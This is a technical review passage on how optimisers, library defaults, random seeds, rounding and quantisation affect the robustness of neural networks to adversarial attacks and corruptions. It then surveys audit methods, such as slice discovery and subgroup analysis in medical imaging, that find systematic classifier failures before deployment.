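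## Experiments that vary the optimiser and the training software

The update rule, default settings and numerical routines in a training library could all affect how a network behaves on inputs that ordinary tests miss. Most experiments have compared update rules, and their results conflict on which one produces the most robust networks, perhaps partly because a rule that protects a network against one kind of attack can leave it exposed to another.

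### One equation, three solutions

Take a linear model like the earlier one, with a single training example, x = (2, 1), and a target score of 1, so that an exact fit needs 2w₁ + w₂ = 1. If training starts from zero and takes very small steps, the result depends on the rule:

- Gradient descent moves along the direction (2, 1) and stops at (0.4, 0.2).
- Sign descent uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so both weights grow equally and stop at (1/3, 1/3).
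- Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient, which is always w₁, and stops at (0.5, 0).

Now an attacker wants to bring the score down to zero. Under the ℓ1 norm, the size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to all the inputs, so the attacker does best to spend the whole budget on the input with the largest weight. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker can change every input by the full budget, so every weight helps. The smallest successful change is therefore 1/max(|w₁|, |w₂|) in the ℓ1 norm, 1/(|w₁| + |w₂|) in the ℓ∞ norm, and 1/√(w₁² + w₂²) in the ℓ2 norm:

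| Rule | Weights | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign descent | (1/3, 1/3) | **3.00** | 2.12 | 1.50 |
| Gradient descent | (0.4, 0.2) | 2.50 | **2.24** | 1.67 |
| Coordinate descent | (0.5, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | **2.00** |

Each rule gives the most robustness against a different attack. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this for linear classifiers in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*. If a flat boundary can separate the training data and training minimises the exponential loss with small enough steps, the three rules approach the classifiers most robust to ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks respectively. This robustness requires no extra computation, whereas adversarial training has to generate attacks throughout and needs a maximum attack size chosen in advance. But the guarantee covers only changes to the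 training examples, and it holds only in the limit of unlimited training.

The way a programmer writes the model can matter as much as the update rule. Suppose each weight is the square of a parameter, so that w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², and gradient descent adjusts u₁ and u₂. Each parameter then grows in proportion to its own size, and the faster one becomes much larger. If both parameters start at 0.001, the weights end at about (0.4996, 0.0007), which is almost the coordinate-descent solution. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) studies a version that also allows negative weights. It shows that adversarial training with gradient descent then favours weights with a small ℓ1 norm, which resist ℓ∞ attacks.

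### Adaptive optimisers on a linear task

Adaptive optimisers such as Adam, RMSProp and Adagrad rescale each parameter's step according to the size of its past gradients. If a gradient stays constant, dividing it by its size leaves only its sign, so theorists often use sign descent as a simplified model of Adam. The linear theory then suggests that Adam should do well against ℓ1 attacks and worse against the more common ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

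Khoury (2020), in *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, analyses a task from Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) that shows how large the difference can be. The first input is the label, +1 or −1, and the next two inputs are always 1. Each positive example also has one input that is zero in every other example, and each negative example has five such inputs.

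When most training examples are positive, an adaptive optimiser started from zero gives all these inputs weights of equal size, and the model labels every new example positive. Gradient descent produces a model that puts nearly all its weight on the first input and classifies every new example correctly. For 60 positive and 40 negative training examples, Khoury's formulas give the following smallest changes to the input that flip a correct answer. The ℓ1 column follows from the same weights.

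| Solution | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.20 | 0.011 | 3 |
| Gradient descent | 0.96 to 1.01 | 0.24 to 0.26 | 0.97 to 1.03 |

Khoury found the ℓ∞ result surprising because the adaptive solution keeps its largest weight small. In the linear theory, however, a small largest weight protects against ℓ1 attacks, and the last column fits that prediction. This protection has little value here, because the adaptive solution gets every negative example wrong. Neither gradient descent nor the adaptive methods find the model that uses only the first input, although it would withstand any ℓ∞ change smaller than 1.

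### SGD, Adam and RMSProp on seven datasets

Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) made the broadest comparison under ordinary training, in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*. They trained networks on seven datasets with SGD, Adam and RMSProp, tried a wide range of step sizes for each, and kept the model with the best ordinary validation accuracy. The three optimisers gave similar ordinary accuracy. The researchers then added random noise to the test images or attacked them under the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The table gives accuracy averaged over these three tests and three training runs, and an upper bound on each network's Lipschitz constant, found by multiplying the bounds for its layers.

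| Dataset | Accuracy: SGD | Adam | RMSProp | Lipschitz bound: SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78.0% | 65.6% | 63.5% | 3.8 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 78.0% | 67.6% | 71.3% | 3.8 | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.2% | 57.7% | 56.5% | 26.8 | 28.7 | 37.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.7% | 45.3% | 47.6% | 40.4 | 41.9 | 41.7 |
| SVHN | 69.1% | 65.6% | 65.4% | 22.7 | 30.5 | 28.3 |
| Caltech101 | 71.4% | 55.0% | 53.2% | 18.5 | 26.2 | 45.8 |
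| Imagenette | 67.6% | 58.9% | 58.0% | 24.0 | 28.6 | 27.1 |

SGD came first on every dataset, beating Adam by 3.5 to 16 percentage points. A developer looking only at ordinary accuracy would have had no reason to expect this. However, the experiment did not include ℓ1 attacks, against which the linear theory predicts an advantage for rules like sign descent.

Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller Lipschitz constants of the SGD networks. The bounds on these constants are lower for SGD on all seven datasets, but they predict the size of the effect poorly. On CIFAR-100, the bound for Adam is only 4 per cent higher than for SGD, yet accuracy differs by 10 points. The bounds are also loose, and they depend on the scale of a network's scores.

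### Fine patterns that the task does not need

Ma and colleagues also asked which features of the images cause the difference. They split each image into cosine waves, ranging from slow changes across the picture to fine checkerboard patterns. They then removed more than half of these waves from the training images, either the finest or the weakest, and the networks still classified ordinary test images well. A network can therefore learn the task without these waves, and ordinary training does little to control how it uses them.

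The researchers then divided the waves into ten bands, from coarse to fine, and added the same amount of noise to one band at a time. Noise in the coarsest band hurt all the networks about equally. In the finer bands, the SGD networks soon became almost insensitive to noise, while the Adam and RMSProp networks often did not. On CIFAR-100, the Adam and RMSProp networks were highly vulnerable to noise in some of the middle and upper bands.

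The two-input example suggests a reason. The only training input is (2, 1), so the perpendicular direction (1, −2) carries no information about the label. Gradient descent from zero ends with weights of 0.4 and 0.2, so moving the input by (1, −2) changes the score by 0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0. Sign descent ends with both weights at 1/3, so the same move changes the score by 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. This does no harm on the training data, but it lets an attacker or camera noise change the score by moving the input in that direction.

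In a similar linear model with three frequencies, one of them absent from the data, Ma and colleagues found that the worst-case error was about 15 per cent higher with sign descent than with gradient descent. Their analysis requires the model to have more weights than the data can determine. This spare capacity makes the difference between optimisers possible, and the choice of optimiser determines how much harm the spare weights do.

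### Optimisers under adversarial training

Khoury compared five optimisers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with both ordinary and adversarial training, and tuned each optimiser's settings for the best robust accuracy. One of the five, SGD with momentum, adds part of the previous step to each new step. The scores below are robust accuracies averaged over all attack budgets from zero to a maximum, so a score of 1 would mean that no attack succeeded.

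| Training, dataset and attack | SGD | SGD with momentum | Adam | RMSProp | Adagrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Ordinary, MNIST, ℓ2 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Ordinary, CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Adversarial, MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
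| Adversarial, MNIST, ℓ2 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Adversarial, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Adversarial, CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

One of the two SGD methods came first or tied for first in six of the eight rows, and Khoury concludes that they consistently produce more robust models. Most of the differences are small, though. The clearest one in favour of SGD appears at a single ℓ∞ budget, 8/255, on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, where SGD with momentum kept 45 per cent accuracy and RMSProp kept 34 per cent. Under ordinary training on MNIST, RMSProp did best at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, keeping 22 per cent accuracy, while Adam, the next best, kept 7 per cent. The linear theory would predict the opposite for a rule that resembles sign descent.

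Khoury also found that adversarial training makes the choice of optimiser matter less. This has been proved for linear regression with ℓ2 attacks, where the adversarial loss almost always has a single best solution, so every optimiser that converges must reach it. Nobody has a comparable proof for deep networks, and the 11-point gap on CIFAR-10 suggests that the result would not hold for them.

Tsilivis and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about adversarial training. They compared gradient descent with sign descent on networks with one hidden layer that distinguished handwritten twos from sevens. Without an attack, the choice between them hardly affected test accuracy. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, both reached 100 per cent robust accuracy on the training images, but sign descent's robust accuracy on test images was 4.11 percentage points higher, averaged over three runs. With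 convolutional networks and all ten digits, gradient descent did better, and its lead grew with fewer training images or a larger budget.

Linear simulations suggest why no optimiser is best in every setting. With few training examples and ℓ∞ attacks, the gap between training and test robustness could be over 20 points larger for gradient descent than for coordinate descent. But the best optimiser depended on the data. Coordinate descent finds solutions that rely on few inputs, which helps when few inputs matter, but it can lose this advantage when many inputs matter and each example contains only a few of them. When the attack budget is close to the largest that any linear classifier can withstand, the optimisers give almost the same solution.

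### Muon

Muon, an optimiser introduced in 2024, has become popular for training large language models. Unlike Adam, it treats a layer's gradient as a matrix, splits it into perpendicular directions and gives each one the same strength. If a gradient has strength 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, Muon's step has strength 1 in both.

In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 18-layer residual network and a small vision transformer on ImageNet with Muon and other optimisers, tuning the step size for each. They tested the networks on images with 15 kinds of ordinary corruption, such as noise, blur and bad weather, rather than on adversarial attacks. Training with Muon gave the highest average accuracy for both networks, although SGD did slightly better on blurred and digitally altered images with the residual network.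 Language models trained with Muon also predicted text with typing errors better than those trained with Adam.

SGD beat Adam on the residual network but did worse than Adam on the transformer. Ma and colleagues report that SGD was more robust on transformers as well, so the ranking evidently depends on the test or on details of training. Ruan and colleagues compare total accuracy on the damaged inputs, so part of Muon's lead may reflect better accuracy in general, as in the experiments by Miller and colleagues.

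Ruan and colleagues also found that the correct label had a larger score lead in most layers of the networks trained with Muon. In the last layer of the vision transformer, the average lead was 3.29 with Muon, compared with 3.13 with Adam and 2.74 with SGD. They did not report how fast the scores change with the input, so the larger leads do not prove that the margins are larger.

Results under attack are more mixed. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, trained five networks on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks. AdamW, in the table, is a version of Adam that handles weight decay separately. These are the robust accuracies at a budget of 8/255, measured at the best point in training:

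| Network | Parameters | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network, 18 layers | 11 million | 45.8% | 39.6% | 43.9% |
| Wide residual network, width factor 10 | 48 million | 44.1% | 42.5% | 46.7% |
| Wide residual network, width factor 20 | 193 million | 41.1% | 42.6% | 46.6% |
| Vision transformer, base | 86 million | 31.0% | 12.1% | 30.4% |
| Vision transformer, large | 303 million | 34.3% | 12.9% | 31.8% |

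The two wide residual networks differ only in width. Doubling the width lowered robust accuracy by 3 points with SGD but made almost no difference with AdamW or Muon. An experimenter who tried only SGD might have attributed the drop to the extra parameters alone, and every experiment on network size that uses a single optimiser carries the same risk.

The table also partly tests the linear theory. When Yan and colleagues attacked these ℓ∞-trained networks under the ℓ1 norm, AdamW did slightly better than SGD on the smallest network (10.1 against 8.1 per cent) but worse on the wide networks (4.4 against 8.0 per cent and 2.5 against 8.3 per cent). The predicted advantage against ℓ1 attacks therefore does not reliably extend to deep networks under adversarial training.

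AdamW's poor results on transformers may reflect poor tuning more than poor robustness, since its ordinary accuracy on them was also below 20 per cent. SGD did best on ImageNet, with 22.2 per cent accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, compared with 19.0 per cent for Muon and 7.6 per cent for AdamW. Yan and colleagues warn that Muon may need more tuning at that scale.

They also proved that Muon with weight decay limits how much any layer can amplify a change in its input. But with their weight decay of 0.0005, the limit is about 2,000 per layer, which is far too loose to explain the measured differences.

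The point at which training stops can matter more than the choice of optimiser. Yan and colleagues used Muon to train the widest residual network against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. Between the best point and the end of training, its accuracy on unaltered images rose from 76.4 to 86.5 per cent, while its accuracy under ℓ1 attack fell from 47.7 to 11.1 per cent.

### Default settings

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the library, because they change the update rule and none reports training the same network under the same rule in two libraries. Ma and colleagues used PyTorch's default configuration, so their results describe each rule in combination with those defaults. Other settings can also differ between optimisers. On CIFAR-10, Khoury used a PyTorch routine to lower the step size automatically for the two SGD methods but mentions no such schedule for the adaptive ones, so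 some of SGD's advantage could come from the schedule.

A library's default starting weights could matter on their own. In the linear analysis by Ma and colleagues, gradient descent never changes the weights on directions that are absent from the data, so the library's starting values for those directions remain in the finished model. With 784 inputs and one output, PyTorch's standard linear layer draws starting weights with a variance of 1/(3 × 784), or about 0.0004. Keras, the usual interface to TensorFlow, uses a variance of 2/785, or about 0.0025, which is about six times as large.

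Suppose 600 of the 784 input directions carry no information and the squares of the weights needed for the task add up to 1. The starting weights left over in those 600 directions add about 0.26 to this sum in PyTorch and 1.53 in Keras. To lower the score by 1, an attacker must then change the input by an ℓ2 distance of 0.89 for the PyTorch model but only 0.63 for the Keras model. The two models give the same answers on ordinary data, and both use plain gradient descent.

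A developer can remove this difference in a linear model by setting its starting weights to zero, as Ma and colleagues suggest. Deep networks need random starting weights, so part of these weights may remain after training, though weight decay would gradually shrink it. The calculation shows that a library default can affect robustness, but it doesn't show that the effect is noticeable in practice.

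### Random seeds and underspecification

The random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. It can change a model's behaviour even when the software and all the settings stay the same. In the two-input example, suppose one run starts at (0, 0) and another at (0.4, −0.8). Both starting points give the training example a score of 0, so gradient descent adds the same (0.4, 0.2) to each:

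| Starting weights | Final weights | Score at (2, 1) | Score at (1, 2) | Smallest ℓ2 change that brings the training score to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.4, 0.2) | 1 | 0.8 | 2.24 |
| (0.4, −0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) | 1 | −0.4 | 1.00 |

No test on multiples of (2, 1) can distinguish these models, but they give opposite answers at (1, 2), and one is more than twice as easy to fool. D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). The training data and the ordinary test do not determine which of many models the developer will get.

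"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" (D'Amour et al., 2020) compares many copies of the same image classifier, trained with different random seeds. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on some kinds of damaged image, such as pixelated ones. The paper reports similar variation in medical imaging, where models that matched on the usual test differed in accuracy on eye photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

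Spare capacity makes underspecification possible, because a model with only one solution would reach it from any seed. But the copies all had the same number of parameters, so capacity alone cannot explain why some failed more than others. The result also weakens comparisons of optimisers based on one run each. Khoury trained a single final model for each setting, so some of the small differences in that table could be due to chance.

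### Rounding, hardware and compilers

Fixing the seed does not always make training repeatable. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, and adding another 1 gives the same result. Adding the two ones first gives 16,777,218. A graphics processor splits long sums among many parallel threads, whose results may arrive in a different order each time. Two runs with the same seed can therefore begin to differ in the last digit, and training can enlarge the difference over thousands of steps.

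Compilers, which translate a program into instructions for the hardware, can also change the rounding. Some merge a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds only once. For example, if a = 1 + 2⁻¹² and a² − (1 + 2⁻¹¹) is calculated in 32-bit arithmetic, the merged operation returns the exact answer, 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸), while two separate operations return zero.

The optimiser determines how much such a difference matters. If this number were a gradient, SGD with a step size of η would move the parameter by only 6 × 10⁻⁸ η. In its first step, Adam moves a parameter by

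η |g| / (|g| + ε)

where g is the gradient and ε here is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With PyTorch's default of ε = 10⁻⁸, the move is 86 per cent of a full step. With 10⁻⁷, the default value in Keras, the same formula gives 37 per cent. Adam can thus turn a rounding error into a nearly full-sized update, although later steps average over many gradients, so errors with random signs partly cancel.

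Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, measured the effect of randomness from hardware, software and the training algorithm. Overall accuracy hardly changed between runs, but accuracy on certain parts of the data varied far more. This resembles what D'Amour and colleagues found with random seeds. Two copies of a model can fail on different inputs even when the software has no bugs.

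### Reduced precision

Many developers train with 16-bit numbers to save memory and time. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. If a weight equals 1 and the optimiser adds 0.001, the result rounds back to 1 and the update is lost. Libraries can avoid this by applying updates to a 32-bit copy of the weights and using the 16-bit format only for other calculations.

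Quantisation goes further by storing a trained network's weights as small integers, often with 8 or 4 bits. Suppose a linear model has 784 weights between −0.1 and 0.1, and every input is 1. With 8 bits, each weight is rounded to one of 256 evenly spaced values, with a typical error of about 0.0002. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.006 with 8 bits and 0.11 with 4 bits. If an input's correct label leads by 0.5, the model would almost certainly still choose it in both cases, but 4-bit rounding could easily reverse a lead of 0.05.

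Quantisation therefore behaves more like random noise than like an attack. It should mainly affect inputs already close to a decision boundary. If a rare group has many such inputs, its accuracy can fall sharply while overall accuracy barely changes.

Quantisation can also make a network look more robust than it is. A rounded value stays constant over a small range and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Attacks that rely on gradients can therefore fail, as they do when a network's scores are very large.

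### Image decoding and resizing

Software can prepare inputs differently in training and in use, even when the network is identical. If an image has fine stripes whose pixels alternate between 0 and 1, a program that halves it by averaging neighbouring pixels produces a uniform grey of 0.5, while one that keeps every second pixel produces solid black or solid white. The results differ by about 128 brightness levels at every pixel, compared with the usual attack budget of 8 levels on CIFAR-10. On a smooth part of an image, where neighbouring pixels are 0.50 and 0.52, the methods differ by only 0.01, or about 2.6 levels.

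The largest differences therefore appear in fine detail. Ma and colleagues found that networks trained with Adam and RMSProp were often more sensitive to noise in fine detail than those trained with SGD. The adaptively trained networks might reasonably be expected to suffer more from a change of resizing method, but the experiments did not test this.

Other mismatches affect the whole image. OpenCV, a widely used image library, loads colours in the order blue, green, red, while many networks expect red first. If a developer trains with one order and deploys with the other, the network receives red tomatoes as blue ones. JPEG decoders can also differ in how they round colours or enlarge the colour channels. These differences are usually much smaller, but they affect every image. Developers can detect them by running the same files through the training and deployment software and comparing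 the pixel values and the network's scores.

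## Audits that look for systematic errors before deployment

An audit looks for groups of inputs on which a finished network fails despite high average accuracy. The simplest kind splits the test data by recorded attributes, such as a patient's age or the type of scanner, and measures the error in each group. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* lists this as an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. But this method works only for recorded attributes, so auditors also need ways to find unlabelled groups.

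### Hidden subgroups in medical images

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied labels that group together cases that differ in important ways. "Lung cancer", for example, covers several kinds of tumour that look different.

Auditors can find such subgroups by having a specialist list them in advance and label the test images accordingly. A radiologist did this for X-rays of 643 hip fractures. The network detected 98.1 per cent of them overall, but only 91.1 per cent of cervical fractures (those in the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0 per cent of subtle ones. It missed about 12 fractures, about 7 of them among the 81 cervical fractures.

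The same method showed that rarity alone does not explain these failures. The measure was the AUC, the chance that a network scores a randomly chosen abnormal image higher than a randomly chosen normal one. On X-rays of bones and joints, the AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images showing metal hardware and 0.76 for those showing degenerative joint disease, even though hardware was much rarer. Poor labels are a more likely cause, because the original labels marked only 60 per cent of the degenerative cases as abnormal.

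A specialist can also look through a network's mistakes for a pattern. A radiologist who did this for pneumothorax (collapsed lung) noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the usual treatment. The network had learned to detect patients whom doctors had already treated. Its AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. This blind spot matters because untreated patients are the ones in danger. The overall AUC of 0.87 hid the difference because 80 per cent of the cases had drains.

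Finally, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried an automatic search, which grouped images by the network's internal features and compared the groups with high and low error. For pneumothorax, 17 per cent of the high-error group had drains, compared with 84 per cent of the low-error group, so a person comparing them would probably have spotted the problem. For the bone and joint X-rays, the two groups had nearly the same rates of hardware and degenerative disease.

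Subgroups can also overlap, which makes it easy to blame the wrong attribute for a model's errors. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined this problem in mammograms. Architectural distortion, a disturbance of the normal tissue pattern, raised the risk of a missed abnormality even after the researchers accounted for breast density, race and age. Density and race had no significant association with missed abnormalities.

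Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did not vary network size, so their audits do not show whether smaller networks would have had the same blind spots. Experiments by Sagawa and colleagues suggest that larger networks could worsen the chest-drain problem if training gave extra weight to rare groups.

### Slice discovery step by step

Slice discovery automates the search for unlabelled groups. A slice is a set of inputs that share some attribute, such as photographs of cows on beaches. For example, an auditor might have 2,000 photographs of cows from outside the training set, and the network might fail to recognise 100 of them.

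The auditor first embeds the photographs, turning each one into a list of numbers so that similar photographs get similar lists. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) used CLIP, a separate model trained on images and their captions, which can place pictures and phrases in the same space. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues instead used the audited network's own internal activations. Their method, PlaneSpot, compresses these to two numbers per image because clusters are usually easier to find in few dimensions.

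The next step is to cluster photographs that have similar content and similar errors. Domino treats each cluster as a Gaussian cloud with its own typical labels and predictions. It fits the clouds so that the following product, summed over the clusters, is as large as possible across the data:

P(cluster) × P(z | cluster) × P(y | cluster)^γ × P(ŷ | cluster)^γ

Here z is the embedding, y is the correct label and ŷ is the network's prediction. If γ is zero, the method clusters examples by content alone. A larger γ favours clusters in which the network makes the same kind of mistake.

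PlaneSpot adds the network's confidence in the correct label as a third coordinate and then clusters the points. It ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors. A cluster of 40 beach photographs with 30 errors scores 0.75 × 30 = 22.5, while a cluster of 400 meadow photographs with 40 errors scores 0.1 × 40 = 4, so the auditor sees the beach photographs first.

Each cluster then needs a description. PlaneSpot leaves this to a person. Domino averages the embeddings in the cluster, subtracts the average for the whole class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the result. For example, subtracting "cow" from "cow on a beach" should leave something close to "beach".

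The last step is to collect new photographs that fit the description and measure the network's accuracy on them. This is essential because the method selected the cluster because it contained errors. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a network that correctly classifies 90 per cent of images of zebras with people. A method that returns only the other 10 per cent would make the network seem to fail on all such images.

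### Recovering planted blind spots

Nobody has a complete list of a real network's blind spots, so researchers test these methods by planting some. Plumb and colleagues generated simple pictures of coloured shapes and trained networks to detect squares. They deliberately mislabelled training images that had certain combinations of features, such as both a square and a circle. The networks learned the wrong answers for these combinations and were about 99 per cent accurate on everything else.

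A method received credit for finding a planted blind spot if the groups it returned lay mostly inside the blind spot and together covered most of it. "Mostly" meant at least 80 per cent for the shapes. Plumb and colleagues lowered this to 50 per cent for photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, where they planted blind spots such as "zebras" and "elephants with people". The table shows the average share of planted blind spots that PlaneSpot, Domino and two other methods found.

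| Method | Shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

Even by the easier standard, the best method missed about half of the blind spots in photographs. All the methods did worse when a network had several blind spots, and most did worse when a blind spot was narrow. This is worrying because a real network may well have many narrow ones. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that blind spots planted with wrong labels may differ from those that arise naturally.

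Eyuboglu and colleagues ran a larger test with 1,235 settings, covering photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They created weak groups by making them rare, by adding a spurious correlation or by mislabelling some of their examples. These are the causes they had found most often in published failures, and network size is not among them. Domino identified 36 per cent of the groups. For photographs, its top phrase matched the group's name or a synonym in 35 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the cause.

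The best embedding also depended on the cause of the failure. The audited network's own activations did much worse than CLIP overall, but came closer when the failure involved a spurious correlation. This makes sense because a network that relies on chest drains has to represent them somewhere. It may also explain why Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' automatic search separated the X-rays with drains but not those with degenerative disease.

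### What people conclude from the groups

A group of errors is useful only if someone interprets it correctly. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed groups of COCO photographs to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe where an object detector failed. Each group came from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random sample of the detector's mistakes. The researchers then found other photographs that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object.

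The students' descriptions were correct 73 per cent of the time with Domino, 49 per cent with PlaneSpot and 35 per cent with a random sample of mistakes. Only the difference between Domino and the random sample was statistically significant. Still, PlaneSpot had found more of the planted blind spots in photographs than Domino, so a method's score on that test may be a poor guide to how much it helps people.

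Descriptions that matched most of a group's photographs were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs shown matched the student's description, the description was correct 60 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all the groups from the two methods. Three students described each group, and they often disagreed. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups, and they gave three different ones for 30 per cent.

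The participants were students judging familiar objects such as giraffes and broccoli, so radiologists looking at X-rays might do better or worse. But the study shows why an auditor should still test each description on new data. A company that believed a false description could spend months collecting photographs of snowy roads for a car that already drives well in snow.

### Audits that use language and image models

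Newer methods often start with a guess about the failure instead of a cluster. In *LADDER* (2024), a language model uses sentences related to a classifier's mistakes to suggest attributes the classifier may rely on. The method then checks whether error is higher on images without each attribute. *GH-ESD* (2025) applies a similar idea to object detection, where an error may stem from an object's small size or its position next to something else. A language model proposes failure patterns, and a vision-language model checks them against specific image regions.

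*HiBug2* (2025) generates a list of attributes, tags the images with them and searches combinations of attributes for high error. Just ten attributes with four values each give 7,680 three-attribute combinations. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would flag about 380 of them by chance even if the network had no blind spots, so this approach also needs fresh data to confirm what it finds.

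Image generators can supply test images when real photographs are scarce. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), a language model writes ten prompts for images that should make a classifier confident if the suspected bias is real, and ten for images that should make it less confident. An image generator then produces the pictures. *Differences That Matter* (2025) trains an auditor model to create images and questions on which the audited model disagrees with several others. This method needs no human labels for the new images, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the models share. Szegedy and colleagues found that separately trained networks share some of their weaknesses.

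Image generators have blind spots too. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) identifies things that some generators generally fail to draw, including bird feeders and shiny DVDs. An auditor who relied on one of these generators could not test a classifier on bird feeders, and might not notice that the test images lacked them. In *FailureAtlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report more than 247,000 groups of failures in one version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and link them to scarce training data.

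Human labels are still useful in small amounts. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of comments that a language model wrongly judged toxic or harmless. Their method chose the mistakes whose group was most uncertain and asked a person to label those. For several groups, it reached competitive accuracy with only 2 to 10 per cent of the available labels.

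Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object that an outside language model can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how the audited network reached its answer. They work with concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" and then use only those predictions to choose a diagnosis. An auditor can switch a concept on or off and measure how much the diagnosis changes. CB-SLICE selects the concepts with the largest effects, clusters the mistakes by the network's scores for them, and names the concepts that define each cluster. In the paper's tests, CB-SLICE recovered known biases better than earlier methods. The explanations come directly from the network, but the method applies only to networks built this way and can name only concepts those networks predict.

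Some auditors also try to repair the errors they find. In *SafeFix*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated images of the failing cases, used a vision-language model to discard the poor images, and retrained the classifier on the rest. They report fewer errors on rare cases and no new faults. However, Plumb and colleagues cite earlier work in which fixing one blind spot often made others worse, so a repaired network needs another full audit.

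### Failures outside the auditor's categories

All these methods find failures only in subgroups that a specialist has thought of, that a database records, or whose members an embedding places close together. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures in medical imaging do not always correspond to the records that developers have.

Embeddings can also omit the information needed to trace an error to its cause. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as small differences in how a machine captured the image. Suppose faint noise from one machine hides small lesions. If the network's features leave out the noise, the X-rays with hidden lesions will be grouped with the healthy ones, and no cluster will link the errors to the machine.

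Some failures do not belong to any subgroup. Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Failure*, studied networks that look for prostate tumours in infrared images. Each image has ten channels, which carry information about the tissue's chemistry. The researchers also stained the same tissue and photographed it in ordinary colour, as pathologists usually do, and trained a 50-layer residual network on each kind of image. Although the infrared images contain more information, they gave worse results:

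| Training images | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stained tissue | 90.1% | 83.9% | 0.908 |
| Infrared | 87.6% | 76.4% | 0.830 |
| Stained look, computed from infrared | 89.5% | 83.2% | 0.894 |

The last row shows that the infrared images contained the necessary information. A program converted them into imitation stained images, and a network trained on these did almost as well as one trained on real stained images. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for infrared and stained images overlap slightly for accuracy but are clearly separate for AUC.

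Oh and colleagues then averaged each infrared image into a single spectrum, which removed all shape and texture, and retrained the network. Its accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, compared with more than 20 points for stained images. The original infrared network had evidently gained almost nothing from the tissue's structure. This resembles the preference for simple features that Shah and colleagues found in artificial data, and Oh and colleagues attribute their result to the same bias.

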